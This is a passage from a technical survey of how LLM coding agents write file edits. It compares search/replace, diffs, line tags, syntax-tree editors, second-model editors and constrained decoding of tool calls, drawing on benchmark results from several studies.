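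`apply_patch` therefore locates edits more like exact replacement than like a standard diff. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of 13 agents, classifies it as a form of string replacement, along with the editors of OpenHands and SWE-agent.

One patch can add, change, rename and delete several files. OpenAI's *Apply Patch* describes a version for developers in which each call handles one file, and the developer's program applies the change and reports it as completed or failed. If the model renames a function in three files and the second update fails, OpenAI leaves the developer to decide whether to undo the first. If the program keeps the first update, the code contains both the old and new names until the model fixes it.

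Some scaffolds choose the edit format based on the model. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenCode gives GPT models a tool like `apply_patch` instead of its string-replacement tools, and that Aider selects from 13 formats.

### What quoting costs

Liu (2026), in *Copy-as-Decode*, compared the token costs of several formats on 97 edits, of which 31 were to prose documents, 33 were bug fixes in Python and 33 were bug fixes in JavaScript. No model wrote these edits. Liu started from the known correct result, used a program to express each change in every format, and then applied it:

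| Format | Average tokens per edit | Failed edits |
|---|---|---|
| Search/replace | 47.8 | 11 |
| Unified diff | 68.4 | 0 |
| Whole file | 273.5 | 0 |
| Copy-as-Decode | 48.0 | 0 |

All 11 search/replace failures occurred because the search text appeared more than once and the tool replaced the first occurrence, which was the wrong one. An editor that requires a unique match would have refused these edits, and a model could then have quoted more context. The 11% failure rate therefore reflects the search text Liu's program chose and the first-match rule. Unified diffs avoided this problem by including line numbers, but they used 42% more tokens than Copy-as-Decode and 43% more than search/replace.

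The number of tokens needed to rewrite a whole file depended on its length. Rewriting averaged 695 tokens for the prose documents, compared with 45 for search/replace. For the short Python functions, it averaged 54 tokens, compared with 38 for search/replace and 55 for a unified diff, so the diff used no fewer tokens than rewriting the file.

Copy-as-Decode is Liu's own format, in which the model lists the line ranges to keep and writes only the new text. For the web shop, it would copy lines 1 to 43, write the new line 44 and copy lines 45 to 120. The format's weakness is its reliance on bare line numbers. When Liu randomly moved the ends of the copied ranges by up to one line, the share of correct results fell from 100% to 15%. If the first range ended at line 42, `rate = 0.0` would disappear from the file without an error. A small model that Liu trained on a few hundred examples produced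 the correct result in 12–17% of attempts, so the perfect score in the table measures what the format can express rather than how reliably a model would use it.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascaded Code Editing*, had models write the edits. They tested three formats on Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming problems in several languages, and allowed a second attempt after a failure:

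| Format | Tokens, DeepSeek-V3 | Solved, DeepSeek-V3 | Solved, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 357,100 | 56.0% | 67.6% |
| Search/replace | 352,500 | 55.6% | 65.8% |
| Unified diff | 381,200 | 52.4% | 64.0% |

Search/replace used only 1.3% fewer tokens than whole-file rewriting, compared with more than 80% fewer in Liu's comparison. Wang and colleagues attribute the small saving to a "Context Tax", meaning that the model has to write the old code as well as the new, often with extra lines around it to show exactly where the edit belongs.

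The tasks probably account for much of the difference as well. Most Aider Polyglot problems start from a short, incomplete file that the model fills with new code, so an edit format has little unchanged text to leave out. The results are weak evidence about a small fix in a 2,000-line file, where rewriting everything would take far more tokens. Each model solved eight fewer problems with unified diffs than with whole-file rewriting, while DeepSeek-V3's totals for search/replace and whole-file rewriting differed by one problem.

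Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, found that rewriting the full file works better than Aider-style diffs for files of fewer than 400 lines, as quoted in Can Bölük's *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (2026). An agent can also switch between formats. In *SWE-Edit* (2026), the model that writes the edits chooses for each task between search/replace and a whole-file rewrite, which it requests by leaving the search text empty.

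### Checking a line number

A bare line number is the simplest way to mark where an edit goes, but if the code shifts by even one line, the number points to the wrong code without an error. Some formats pair the number with something the tool can compare with the file.

Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a model that suggests edits while a developer is typing. It writes a file path and line number, then at least one removed line, then any new lines:

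```
/repo/shop/pricing.py:44
-    if quantity > 10:
+    if quantity >= 10:
```

To insert a line, the model must remove an existing line and add it back with the new one. In early experiments, this requirement reduced off-by-one errors in line numbers. Writing out the old line may help because it ties the number to a particular piece of code. During development, models still sometimes wrote the correct new lines but put them one or a few lines away from where they belonged.

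In an online experiment with Copilot users, the new format and model produced 58.93% fewer output tokens than the previous system. That system included a model that rewrote everything from two lines above the cursor to five lines below it, even if only one word changed, so the figure doesn't measure the saving over search/replace. The format may not be responsible for the whole reduction, because the experiment also replaced two models with one.

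Bölük's format, hashline, identifies lines by tags of two or three characters rather than by quoting the old code. If line 44 has changed since the model read it, its tag, `e1`, should no longer match, and the tool rejects the edit.

A short tag can still match by chance after its line has changed. A two-character hexadecimal tag has 16 × 16 = 256 possible values. If the hash function spreads lines evenly over these values, a changed line will keep its old tag about once in 256 times, or 0.4%. Only edits whose target has changed are at risk, so if these made up 2% of an agent's edits, about one edit in 12,800 would wrongly pass the check.

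More possible values make this rarer. According to *Hashline Integration Plan*, a later version of Bölük's tool uses 647 letter pairs, chosen because each is a single token. The extension *pi-hashline-edit-pro* (yugimob, 2026) has three-character tags with 262,144 (2^18) possible values.

Longer tags don't help if two lines are identical. Suppose a settings file has a five-line block for each of several services, and every block contains the line `retries = 3`. If a colleague adds a block at the top after the model reads the file, the line number the model noted points to the same line in a different service's block. The tag still matches, so the edit goes to the wrong service. The claim on the page for *pi-hashline-edit*, another such tool, that edits "never land on the wrong line" is too strong for this reason alone.

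The tool can also miss a change inside a range of lines. In Bölük's notation, the model replaces lines 1 to 3 by giving the labels of lines 1 and 3. If the tool checks only those two tags, it will overwrite a colleague's change to line 2. Tags also don't prevent the model from choosing the wrong line. If the model chooses line 71 by mistake but copies its label correctly, the tool will change the shipping rule.

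antirez, a programmer building an agent for models that run locally, closes the gap in ranges by requiring a tag for every line the edit replaces. These tags have four characters and take about 2.5 tokens each. The model doesn't have to repeat old code, but the viewer now adds a tag to every line it displays, whether or not the model edits that line.

For a view of 300 lines, the tags add about 750 input tokens. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (Lamberti, 2026) uses prices for Claude models at which an output token costs five times as much as an input token. At that ratio, the tags cost as much as 150 output tokens, so an edit would have to avoid quoting about 15 lines of ten tokens each to recover their cost. This estimate excludes the tokens for labels in the edit and the cost of sending the tagged text again in later calls. For a one-line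 fix, exact replacement would often be cheaper.

antirez also considers a single checksum for the whole file. The model would then give plain line numbers and one code, which costs fewer tokens and makes long ranges easy to write. The drawback is that any change to the file, even in an unrelated function, would cause the tool to reject the edit. In use, antirez found edits with line tags faster and more reliable, but did not measure the savings.

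### The dispute over tagged lines

Bölük compared tagged lines with exact replacement and a patch format like `apply_patch`. The 180 tasks came from React's JavaScript code. For each task, a program introduced a small fault into a file, such as a swapped operator or a missing early return, and the model received a plain English description of the fault. Each of the 16 models attempted every task three times in each format. An attempt succeeded if the repaired file matched the original after formatting.

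The patch format did worst for nearly every model. Patches failed 50.7% of the time for Grok 4 and 46.2% for GLM-4.7, which Bölük attributes to the models' unfamiliarity with a format designed for OpenAI's models. With tagged lines, Grok Code Fast 1's score rose from 6.7% to 68.3%, and Grok 4 Fast used 61% fewer output tokens because it no longer kept retrying failed edits.

The rise to 68.3% is measured against patches, so a developer who already uses exact replacement can't tell from it how much tags would add. Bölük reports only that tags did as well as exact replacement or better for most models. Gemini 3 Flash scored 78.3% with tags, 5.0 points more than with the best alternative, a difference of about 27 of its 540 attempts. *pi linehash edit*, the page for a similar tool, points out that Bölük had written a tag-based editor before testing one.

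To check the result, nwyin had three models make the small repairs described earlier, 20 in each language, with both tags and exact replacement. Added together, they solved these numbers of tasks:

| Language | Exact replacement | Tagged lines |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 50 of 60 | 41 of 60 |
| TypeScript | 48 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Rust | 45 of 60 | 47 of 60 |

Neither format did consistently better. nwyin suspects that tags do worse in Python because indentation is part of its syntax. With exact replacement, the model writes the old indentation just before the new line, which may help it indent the new line correctly. But Gemini 3 Flash alone accounts for five of the nine lost Python tasks, and a gap of this size could be due to chance. nwyin also ran the tagged version earlier than the exact-replacement version.

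The two benchmarks differ in several ways:

| | Bölük | nwyin |
|---|---|---|
| Language | JavaScript | Python, TypeScript, Rust |
| Models | 16 | 3 |
| Attempts per model and format | 540 | 60 |
| Formats compared with tags | Patch, exact replacement | Exact replacement |
| Feedback from a language server | Yes, according to nwyin | No |

A language server is a program that reports errors in code as it changes. nwyin argues that this feedback makes the formats harder to compare, because a model can use it to correct a bad edit. Bölük's post mentions only tools for reading, editing and writing files. Even if all three formats had the same feedback, it could change the size of the gaps between them, because error reports help more when a format produces more broken edits.

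The results conflict less than they seem to. TypeScript is an extension of JavaScript, and on nwyin's TypeScript tasks Gemini 3 Flash also scored five points higher with tags, although that is a difference of one task. The largest gain Bölük reports, for Grok Code Fast 1, came from avoiding a patch format the model handled badly. nwyin tested no patch format and concludes that the model matters much more than the choice between tags and exact replacement. Neither test changed a file between the read and the edit, so neither measured the protection tags are meant to provide.

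People sometimes cite Lamberti's study as further evidence for tags. The page for *pi-better-edit*, another tool that anchors edits to lines, cites it for savings of 22% and 58% in generated tokens. Lamberti's current figures are 14.7% for Claude Opus and 50.5% for Claude Sonnet. The experiment compared two ways of giving the model a reviewer's requests, either as a plain list or as comments that quoted the code and gave its line number. It didn't compare edit formats, and for files of more than 100 lines, the models answered with search/replace blocks in both cases.

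The study does show how smaller models fail with search/replace. Five models of 8 to 30 billion parameters made 2,340 attempts on these larger files, and 1,558 failed:

| Cause | Failed attempts |
|---|---|
| Malformed edit markers | 497 |
| Whole script instead of edit blocks | 342 |
| Reasoning used up the output budget | 246 |
| Edit applied, but the requested changes were wrong | 217 |
| Answer cut off at the output limit | 185 |
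| Search text not in the file | 66 |
| Other | 5 |

Search text that matched nothing caused only 4% of the failures. All 66 cases came from one model, qwen2.5-coder, and only when the request was a plain list; none occurred when the request quoted the line to change. But when Lamberti moved the comments five lines away and quoted the code found there, the same model's share of correct results fell from 94% to zero, even though the comments still described the right change.

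## Edits addressed to functions and edits applied by a second model

With every format so far, the model has to copy old code, a line number or a tag from the file. Two other designs avoid most of this copying. The editor can find the code by the name of its function, or the agent can describe the change in plain language and have a second model write it into the file.

To find a function by name, the editor parses the file into a syntax tree, the kind of structure that a compiler or interpreter also builds. The tree for the web shop's `pricing.py` has a node for each function, with its start and end. The model can then replace `bulk_discount` without quoting the old version:

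```bash
editCode shop/pricing.py replace_node bulk_discount \
  --replacement 'def bulk_discount(quantity):
    """Return the discount rate for an order."""
    rate = 0.0
    if quantity >= 10:
        rate = 0.05
    if quantity >= 100:
        rate = 0.10
    return rate'
```

The shipping rule on line 71 is in another function, so this edit can't change it. The edit also still works if a colleague has removed two imports from the top of the file.

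The model has to write eight lines, though, compared with four for exact replacement. Seven of them repeat the old code, and the editor has nothing to compare them with. If the model miscopies `0.10` as `0.01`, the discount on large orders silently drops to 1%. Referring to a function by name reduces the model's output the most when it deletes a long function, because it doesn't have to write any code.

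### How CODESTRUCT reads and edits code

*CODESTRUCT*, from Amazon's AWS AI Labs, gives agents two tools that work this way. What `readCode` returns depends on the request:

- For a folder, it lists the files.
- For a range of lines, it returns those lines.
- For a short file (the paper suggests a limit of 10,000 characters), it returns the whole text.
- For a longer file, it returns only the signatures, which are the names and arguments of the functions and classes.
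- For a file and a name, it returns the complete code of every match. The matching is loose, so `guf` finds `get_user_file`, but `User.load` finds only methods of the class `User`.

`editCode` takes a file, a name, an operation and usually some new code. It then works through these steps:

1. Parse the file, or reuse the tree from an earlier call.
2. Look up the name in the tree, and return an error if it isn't there.
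3. Indent the new code to fit its position.
4. Insert the new code after the named function or class, replace it, or remove it.
5. Check the result for syntax errors. If there are any, return an error and leave the file as it was.
6. Write the file.

The syntax check in step 5 is narrower than SWE-agent's linter, so a model can remove an argument from a function's signature in one edit and clean up its uses in the next. No step compares the function with the version the model read, so if a colleague has corrected `bulk_discount` in the meantime, the replacement erases the correction.

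### What the tools changed

The researchers tested six models on SWE-bench Verified with both these tools and SWE-agent's text tools. The text version also had a map of the repository's files and function signatures, so the models could look up where a function was with either set of tools.

| Model | Resolved, text tools | Resolved, CODESTRUCT | Change in cost | Edit errors per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
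| GPT-5 | 66.0% | 67.2% | −19.5% | 0.85 → 0.10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.4% | 62.0% | −32.6% | 1.13 → 0.25 |
| GPT-5-nano | 19.6% | 40.4% | +40.8% | 0.91 → 1.09 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 61.2% | 66.2% | −12.1% | 0.91 → 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.8% | 16.0% | −17.4% | 13.0 → 10.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2% | 13.0% | −38.1% | 14.2 → 12.0 |

GPT-5 gained six tasks and Qwen3-8B lost one. Differences this small could be noise. *SWE-Edit* ran GPT-5 three times in each of several set-ups on the same benchmark, and the standard deviation between runs reached 1.6 points.

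GPT-5-nano's gain of 104 tasks is far too large for that. Because of the drop in empty patches described earlier, it submitted 197 more patches that changed something. The share of its non-empty patches that solved the task rose only from 37% to 44%. If that share had stayed at 37%, the extra patches would still have added about 72 solved tasks, so roughly 70% of the gain came from submitting non-empty patches more often.

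GPT-5-nano's edit errors rose by 20% over the same runs. The researchers attribute the rise to the model finding the right code more often and continuing to try to edit it, instead of giving up as it had before. This fits the drop in empty patches, but they don't report how many edits the model attempted, so its error rate per edit may have gone up or down.

The error counts are also rough. The researchers searched the logs for an editing tool's name followed by "error" or "fail", so a successful edit to code containing either word could be counted as an error. They attribute most of the text editor's errors to exact matching, yet found no messages in the logs about missing or duplicated text.

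To see what each tool contributed, they removed one at a time and let the agent fall back on text tools for that job:

| Tools | Resolved, Qwen3-32B | Cost | Resolved, GPT-5-mini | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text tools only | 14.8% | $56 | 60.4% | $151 |
| `readCode`, editing as text | 12.8% | $44 | 60.6% | $141 |
| `editCode`, reading as text | 8.2% | $65 | 56.8% | $109 |
| Both | 16.0% | $46 | 62.0% | $102 |

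Both models lost more solved tasks without `readCode` than without `editCode`. But `readCode` alone did no better overall than plain text tools, adding one solved task for GPT-5-mini and losing ten for Qwen3-32B, so the larger drop doesn't show that the gain comes mainly from reading. The researchers suspect that removing `readCode` also did harm because the agent's prompts and plans still assumed it could fetch functions by name. If so, the drop overstates the value of reading by name.

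The results for cost were different. For GPT-5-mini, adding only `editCode` to the text tools cut the cost by 28%, while adding only `readCode` cut it by 6%. For Qwen3-32B, `readCode` lowered the cost and `editCode` alone raised it. The test didn't include GPT-5-nano, so it doesn't show how much of the one large gain came from editing.

One detailed example suggests that CODESTRUCT's advantage comes from how the agent reads code. On a task from the web framework Django, the text agent took 21 steps to find the code and the CODESTRUCT agent took two. Both agents' edits worked on the first attempt, according to the paper.

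On CodeAssistBench, a set of 135 programming conversations in seven languages, all six models scored higher with the new tools, but four of them gained only one task, so these results add little evidence.

Kiro, Amazon's coding product, now includes an editor of this kind. One of its operations changes code inside a named function, so a model could fix one line without rewriting a long function. In the web shop, `if quantity > 10:` occurs only once within `bulk_discount`, so quoting just that line would be enough to locate the edit. On 50 benchmark tasks, Kiro's developers measured 34% fewer model calls and 30% fewer output tokens than with text tools, but they don't report how many tasks the agent solved.

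### Rewriting a block instead of scattered lines

CODESTRUCT changes both how an agent finds code and how it edits it. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested editing separately by putting all the code in the prompt and training copies of the same model to write different edit formats.

Two of the formats follow the code's structure. In BlockDiff, the smallest unit of change is a block, such as an `if` statement or a loop, and in FuncDiff it is a function. The model writes out the old unit and then the new one. For the web shop, BlockDiff would replace the two-line `if` statement, while FuncDiff would replace all eight lines of `bulk_discount`. The model still has to quote old code, but it quotes a complete unit instead of a few lines from the middle of one.

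To create the training examples, a program compared the code before and after each known edit and found the smallest block that contained each change. If that block's text occurred more than once in the file, the program added neighbouring blocks, then the block enclosing them, until the text was unique. The tool that applies the edits searches for the old text without needing a syntax tree. It tolerates differences in whitespace if necessary and rejects an edit unless it finds exactly one match.

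With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, the average scores on four sets of Python problems were:

| Format | Solved |
|---|---|
| Unified diff, with line numbers shown in the code | 37.7% |
| Diff with context lines but no line numbers | 54.4% |
| BlockDiff | 56.0% |
| FuncDiff | 57.3% |
| Full code | 57.1% |
| FuncDiff or full code, chosen by the model | 58.0% |

Dropping line numbers made by far the largest difference. Moving from context lines to whole functions added another 2.9 points, enough for the diff to match full code. On an older model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, full code still scored slightly higher than FuncDiff.

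The last row uses a method called AdaEdit. For each training example, Cheng and colleagues counted the tokens in the diff and in the full code and kept the shorter one as the answer. This taught the model to predict which format would be shorter before writing either. Choosing between BlockDiff and full code, the trained model was correct 91% of the time. GPT-5, given only a description and one example, was correct 57% of the time.

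On 80 problems with more than 300 tokens of code, AdaEdit with FuncDiff used 26% fewer tokens than writing out the full code and solved about as many problems. This code is short, so the saving may well be larger in long files.

### Giving the edit to a second model

An agent can also leave the choice of format to another model. In May 2024, Cursor announced an early version of this design, a model that rewrote whole files at 1,000 tokens per second. Bind's *How Cursor AI Implemented Instant Apply*, a repost of the method, describes how a strong model such as GPT-4o planned the change in a chat and a specially trained version of Llama 3 applied it by writing the new file.

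Most of a rewritten file is identical to the old one, and Cursor used this to speed up the model. A simple program guessed the next stretch of text, and the model checked many of the guessed tokens at once instead of producing them one by one. This made the model about 13 times as fast.

*SWE-Edit* divides the work among a main agent, a viewer and an editor. The main agent, GPT-5, decides what to look for and what to change. The viewer, GPT-5-mini, receives a file and a question, such as "Where does the shop set the bulk discount?", and returns the relevant line ranges. The editor, also GPT-5-mini, receives a file and an instruction, such as "In `bulk_discount`, give the 5% rate to orders of 10 or more", and makes the change.

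GPT-5-mini must still either use an exact-match editor, which requires it to quote the old code exactly, or rewrite the file. But it works with one file and one instruction, while the main agent's context window may contain forty earlier steps. The tool then shows the main agent the parts of the file that changed.

The researchers ran each version three times on SWE-bench Verified:

| Set-up | Resolve rate | Cost | Edits without a format error |
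|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text tools | 69.9% | $244 | 93.4% |
| With the viewer | 70.3% | $225 | 94.3% |
| With the editor | 71.3% | $268 | 96.1% |
| With both | 72.0% | $200 | 96.9% |

The editor cost only about $5 per run. The total cost rose because the main agent opened files more often, 7.8 times per task instead of 5.8, perhaps because it had to understand the code better to describe an edit in words. Adding the viewer made this extra reading cheap, since GPT-5-mini processed the full files and passed on only part of their text. Using the editor and viewer together saved 17.9% of the original cost.

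The editor seems to have contributed more solved tasks than the viewer, whereas CODESTRUCT reports the opposite result from removing its tools. But the two middle rows differ by five tasks, and scores with the viewer alone varied by more than that between runs.

Three other main models, Kimi K2, MiniMax-M2.1 and GLM-4.7, had much more trouble with the ordinary editor. On 100 tasks, they each made between 76% and 82% of their edits without a format error, compared with at least 94% with SWE-Edit. Their resolve rates rose by only 1.6 to 4.1 points, so the agents had evidently been recovering from most failed edits by retrying.

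A correctly formatted edit can still be wrong. One test used 500 changes from real pull requests, each with a written instruction. GPT-5-mini produced a usable edit 96.1% of the time, but GPT-4.1, acting as judge, rated only 77.5% equivalent to the human change. Some of the gap may come from vague instructions that allow several good answers, and the rest would be wrong edits that raised no error.

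A weak editor can also make the agent worse. SWE-Edit resolved 68.5% of tasks with Qwen3-8B as the editor, fewer than with no second model. Training Qwen3-8B to choose between search/replace and whole-file rewriting brought the score back to 69.9%. Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the editor added 0.4 percentage points and made the editor 5.8 times as expensive.

### Where each design breaks

**Duplicate names** are a problem for any editor that looks up functions by name, as Althoubi's wrong-function edits showed. Adding the class name helps when two classes have methods with the same name, but it isn't always enough. In Python, the code that reads a property and the code that sets it can share a name:

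```python
class Order:
    @property
    def total(self):
        return self._total

    @total.setter
    def total(self, value):
        self._total = value
```

The name `Order.total` matches both the getter and the setter. The published steps of `editCode` include an error for a name with no match, but not for a name with two. An implementation that took the first match could replace the getter with the new setter code, and the file would still parse. A second model can follow an instruction to change "the setter of `total`", but it might still pick the wrong method.

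**Code outside any function**, such as imports and settings like `BULK_MINIMUM = 10`, has no function name to look up. Neither does most of the text in a README. Kiro's editor has a special target for the end of a file, which lets an agent add code there but not change an import at the top. CODESTRUCT's agents still had a text editor for such cases. Cheng and colleagues treat each run of lines between functions as its own block, so their format covers the whole file.

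`editCode` can't edit **files that don't parse**, as its developers acknowledge. They argue that committed code nearly always parses, but an agent can break a file itself with a bad `sed` command and then be unable to repair it with `editCode`. Even if the parser can still find the named function, step 5 rejects an edit that fixes one of two syntax errors, because the other remains. Cheng and colleagues wrap the broken region in a block and edit it as text. A second model also works from the text, so it can read the broken code.

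Unrequested changes are the main danger of using a second model. Suppose the main agent writes, "Give the discount to orders of 10 or more." The second model rewrites the whole file and fixes the discount, but it also changes a similar comparison on line 71 to `>=`, which breaks the shipping rule. A syntax-tree editor can't make this mistake when the agent has named `bulk_discount`, because it changes only that function.

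Models often change more code than they need to. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) tested this by inserting small faults into the solutions of 400 programming problems, so that the smallest possible repair was known. Even strong models such as GPT-5.5 rewrote code unrelated to the fault. Telling the models to preserve the original code reduced unnecessary changes by about a third and raised the share of correct repairs by 2.3 percentage points. The models had to find the bugs themselves, and a model given a precise instruction may make fewer unnecessary changes.

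The damage can build up over many edits. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, three leading models, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, corrupted an average of 25% of document content in long series of editing tasks across 52 professional fields. Only some of those documents were code, where tests can expose mistakes.

Gemini CLI calls a model to repair an edit only after its matchers have failed, which limits its exposure to the model's mistakes, whereas SWE-Edit passes every edit through a model. A scaffold that does this could compare the file before and after each edit and reject any change outside the function the main agent named. The editing model could still work from a plain description, but it could no longer break the shipping rule while fixing the discount.

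## Tool schemas and the formats a model was trained on

In most of the failures so far, the model quoted text that was missing from the file or appeared in it twice. An edit can also fail because the tool call has the wrong form. The scaffold may be unable to parse it, or the call may lack a required argument or include one that the tool schema doesn't allow. The scaffold then rejects the call without comparing it with the file, so the edit fails even if it quotes the file correctly.

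### From text to tool call

A model writes a tool call one token at a time, like the rest of its output. For an edit, the steps are roughly these:

1. The provider's server combines the tool schemas, the instructions and the history into one long prompt. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, it writes the schemas in a syntax the model saw during training.
2. The model writes a marker that announces a call, followed by the tool's name and arguments.
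3. The server or the scaffold parses the arguments, which are usually in JSON.
4. The scaffold checks them against the schema.
5. The editor runs and searches the file for the old text.

Source code is awkward to write in JSON, because JSON uses quotation marks and backslashes for its own purposes. Suppose the web shop contains this line:

```python
print("Order saved\n")
```

Inside a JSON string, each inner quotation mark needs a backslash, and the backslash needs a second one:

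```json
"print(\"Order saved\\n\")"
```

If the model omits the backslash before the first inner quotation mark, the string ends after `print(` and the parser rejects the call. If it writes `\n` instead of `\\n`, the JSON is valid, but the parser turns `\n` into a real line break. That line break makes the match fail if it is in the old text, and if it is in the new text, it splits the Python string across two lines, so Python can't load the file.

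Models can also misplace brackets in a tool call's JSON. trungutt, a contributor to the open-source docker-agent, examined 53 edit calls from several sessions and found that 11 (21%) contained malformed JSON, typically with one extra `}` or `]`. The edited files also contained many brackets, and trungutt thinks these made the model lose track of the nesting.

Software between the model and the tool can also damage a correct call. According to AWS's *Anthropic Claude tool use*, line breaks at the end of an argument sometimes disappeared before Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a replacement that needed a final line break could run into the next line of code. Pi has a parser that salvages incomplete JSON while a call is still arriving. As Barbaste and colleagues point out, a salvaged call can pass the schema check with half the new text missing, so Pi needs a separate guard against truncated calls.

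### Invented fields in Pi's edit tool

In July 2026, Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, described a failure in which the content was right and only the form was wrong. Pi's edit tool accepts several replacements in one call, so its schema has a list called `edits`, and each item has an `oldText` and a `newText`. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes added a field of their own. For the web shop, such a call would look like this:

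```json
{"path": "shop/pricing.py",
 "edits": [{
   "oldText": "    rate = 0.0\n    if quantity > 10:",
   "newText": "    rate = 0.0\n    if quantity >= 10:",
   "requireUnique": true}]}
```

Pi's loop validates tool calls, according to Zechner (2025), *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*. Pi therefore rejected edit calls that included fields missing from the schema, such as `requireUnique`, and asked the model to try again. The invented field names varied from call to call and included `matchCase`, `in_file`, `notes`, `cost` and `oldText2`. In every rejected call that Ronacher inspected, the old and new text were exactly correct.

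The failure was hard to reproduce. A fresh request to edit a file never triggered it. It appeared only in some sessions where the model had read files, diagnosed a problem and then written an edit of several lines. Ronacher eventually reproduced it with another user's transcripts. When Opus 4.8 continued that user's session, about 20% of its calls failed. If every retry had the same chance of failing, the agent would need 1.25 calls per edit on average.

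Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the failure rate. Turning on strict mode, which prevents the model from writing anything the schema forbids, eliminated the failures. Neither Anthropic's older models nor the OpenAI Codex models that Ronacher tested showed the problem.

Ronacher doesn't report how many times each version ran. This matters most for the halved failure rate, which could easily be chance if each version ran 50 times (about ten failures against five) but would be convincing with 500 runs each.

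### Did a forgiving scaffold teach the habit?

Newer models usually make fewer mistakes of this kind, so Ronacher looked for a cause in their training. Claude Code's edit tool has a flat schema, with a file path, an old string, a new string and an optional `replace_all`. Its code also tolerates many mistakes by accepting alternative argument names, converting values of the wrong type, repairing broken character codes and silently dropping fields it doesn't recognise.

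If Anthropic trains its models by reinforcement learning in Claude Code or a close imitation, a call with a stray field would still change the file and the task could still succeed. The model would then receive the same reward as for a clean call, so training would not discourage the stray field. The model would also have learned that an edit may include one optional extra field. Pi's schema defines no such field, so the model makes up a name for it, a different one each time.

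| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 add invented fields to correct edits in Pi | Observed in repeated runs, from very few users' transcripts |
| Claude Code repairs malformed calls and drops unknown fields | Observed in its minified code |
| Anthropic trains its models in Claude Code or something like it | Inferred |
| Tolerance during training caused the invented fields | Inferred |
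| How often ordinary Pi sessions have this problem | Unknown |
| Whether Claude Fable has it too | Unknown, since Ronacher left it out |

Unlike difficulty with JSON alone, the hypothesis explains why newer models did worse. But it doesn't explain why the model's earlier reasoning would double the failure rate.

The nested list may also be part of the cause. Ronacher believes, based on markers that have leaked into Claude's visible output, that Claude writes a simple text argument verbatim but writes a list of objects as JSON. If so, Claude can write code plainly when using Claude Code's flat tool but has to escape every line when using Pi's. The invented fields appear just after a long escaped string, where the model has to choose between closing the object and adding another field. Running the same sessions with a flat tool that keeps Pi's names would help separate the two causes. If the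 extra fields disappeared, nesting would be the more likely cause.

A scaffold that receives an unknown field can reject the call, as Pi does, or ignore the field, as Claude Code does. Ignoring `requireUnique` is harmless in an editor that always requires a unique match, but ignoring `in_file` could change the wrong file if its value differs from the path. In the calls that Ronacher shows, `oldText2` and `newText2` were empty. If they had contained a second replacement, ignoring them would have lost half the edit while the tool reported success.

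OpenAI's developers have faced the same choice. GPT-4.1 sometimes wrote invalid calls to `apply_patch`, always in a predictable way, so Bolin's *fix: provide tolerance for apply_patch tool* added a lenient mode to Codex's parser to recover from them. Programs have to request that mode explicitly because Bolin didn't want the invalid form to become a de facto standard.

### How constrained decoding works

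Strict mode relies on grammar-constrained decoding, which acts while the model is still writing the call:

1. The server compiles the tool schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may come next at each point in the text.
2. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token.
3. The sampler, the program that picks the token, rules out those that would break the grammar and scales up the probabilities of the rest.
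4. It picks one of the remaining tokens, moves to the next point in the grammar and repeats the process.

Suppose the model in the Pi call has just closed the string after `newText` and assigns 80% probability to a closing brace and 20% to a comma. Both required fields are present and the schema allows no others, so the grammar permits only the brace. The brace's probability rises to 100%, and the model can't add a `requireUnique` field.

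Anthropic promises in *Strict tool use* that a call made in strict mode will name an existing tool and have arguments that fit the schema. Without it, a model might write `"2"` where the tool needs the number 2, or leave out a required field.

The grammar can't check whether the arguments are right. `oldText` can be any string, so the model can still invent the old code, quote the shipping rule on line 71 or name a file that doesn't exist. Strict mode helped so much in Ronacher's case because the content of the edits was already correct. It wouldn't have fixed any edit in which the model quoted code that wasn't in the file.

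A grammar can also push a model towards text it would rarely write. OpenAI warns that the model may then produce very long or repetitive output that obeys the grammar but makes no sense. Ronacher had been sceptical of constrained decoding because of such losses in quality, but became more favourable to it after this bug.

Complex schemas are slow to compile. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* limits a request to 20 strict tools, with at most 24 optional arguments and 16 that accept more than one type across all of them. Each optional argument roughly doubles part of the grammar, and compilation stops after 180 seconds. Strict schemas also can't express some rules. For example, they can require a line number to be an integer but not to be at least 1, so the scaffold has to check the minimum.

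The guarantee also has exceptions. Output can break the schema if the model refuses the request or reaches its output limit halfway through the call. The model may also change the capitalisation of an argument that must be one of a fixed list of strings.

Claude Code doesn't use strict mode, and Ronacher presumes that these limits are the reason. Barbaste and colleagues counted 43 tools in Claude Code, more than twice as many as can be strict in one request, although it loads only some of them at the start. The limits shouldn't be a problem for Pi, which has seven tools. Anthropic advises developers with many tools to make only the critical ones strict, and a file editor would be an obvious choice.

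OpenAI recommends strict mode for every function, but *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, its guide for developers who build their own scaffolds, turns strict mode off in the sample shell tool. That tool has several optional arguments, and strict mode would require the model to fill in every one, even if only with an empty value.

### A grammar for patches

A grammar can also describe formats other than JSON. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced tools that receive plain text, and Codex began to use one for `apply_patch`. *[apply_patch] freeform apply_patch tool* explains that the developers wanted to avoid JSON's escaping problems. In a plain-text patch, the model writes `print("Order saved\n")` exactly as it appears in the file. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models couldn't use such tools and kept the JSON version. *Codex CLI Deletes Function-Style apply_patch* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex removed the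 JSON version in May 2026.

OpenAI publishes a grammar that developers can attach to the plain-text tool. Two of its rules are:

```
start: begin_patch hunk+ end_patch
change_line: ("+" | "-" | " ") /(.*)/ LF
```

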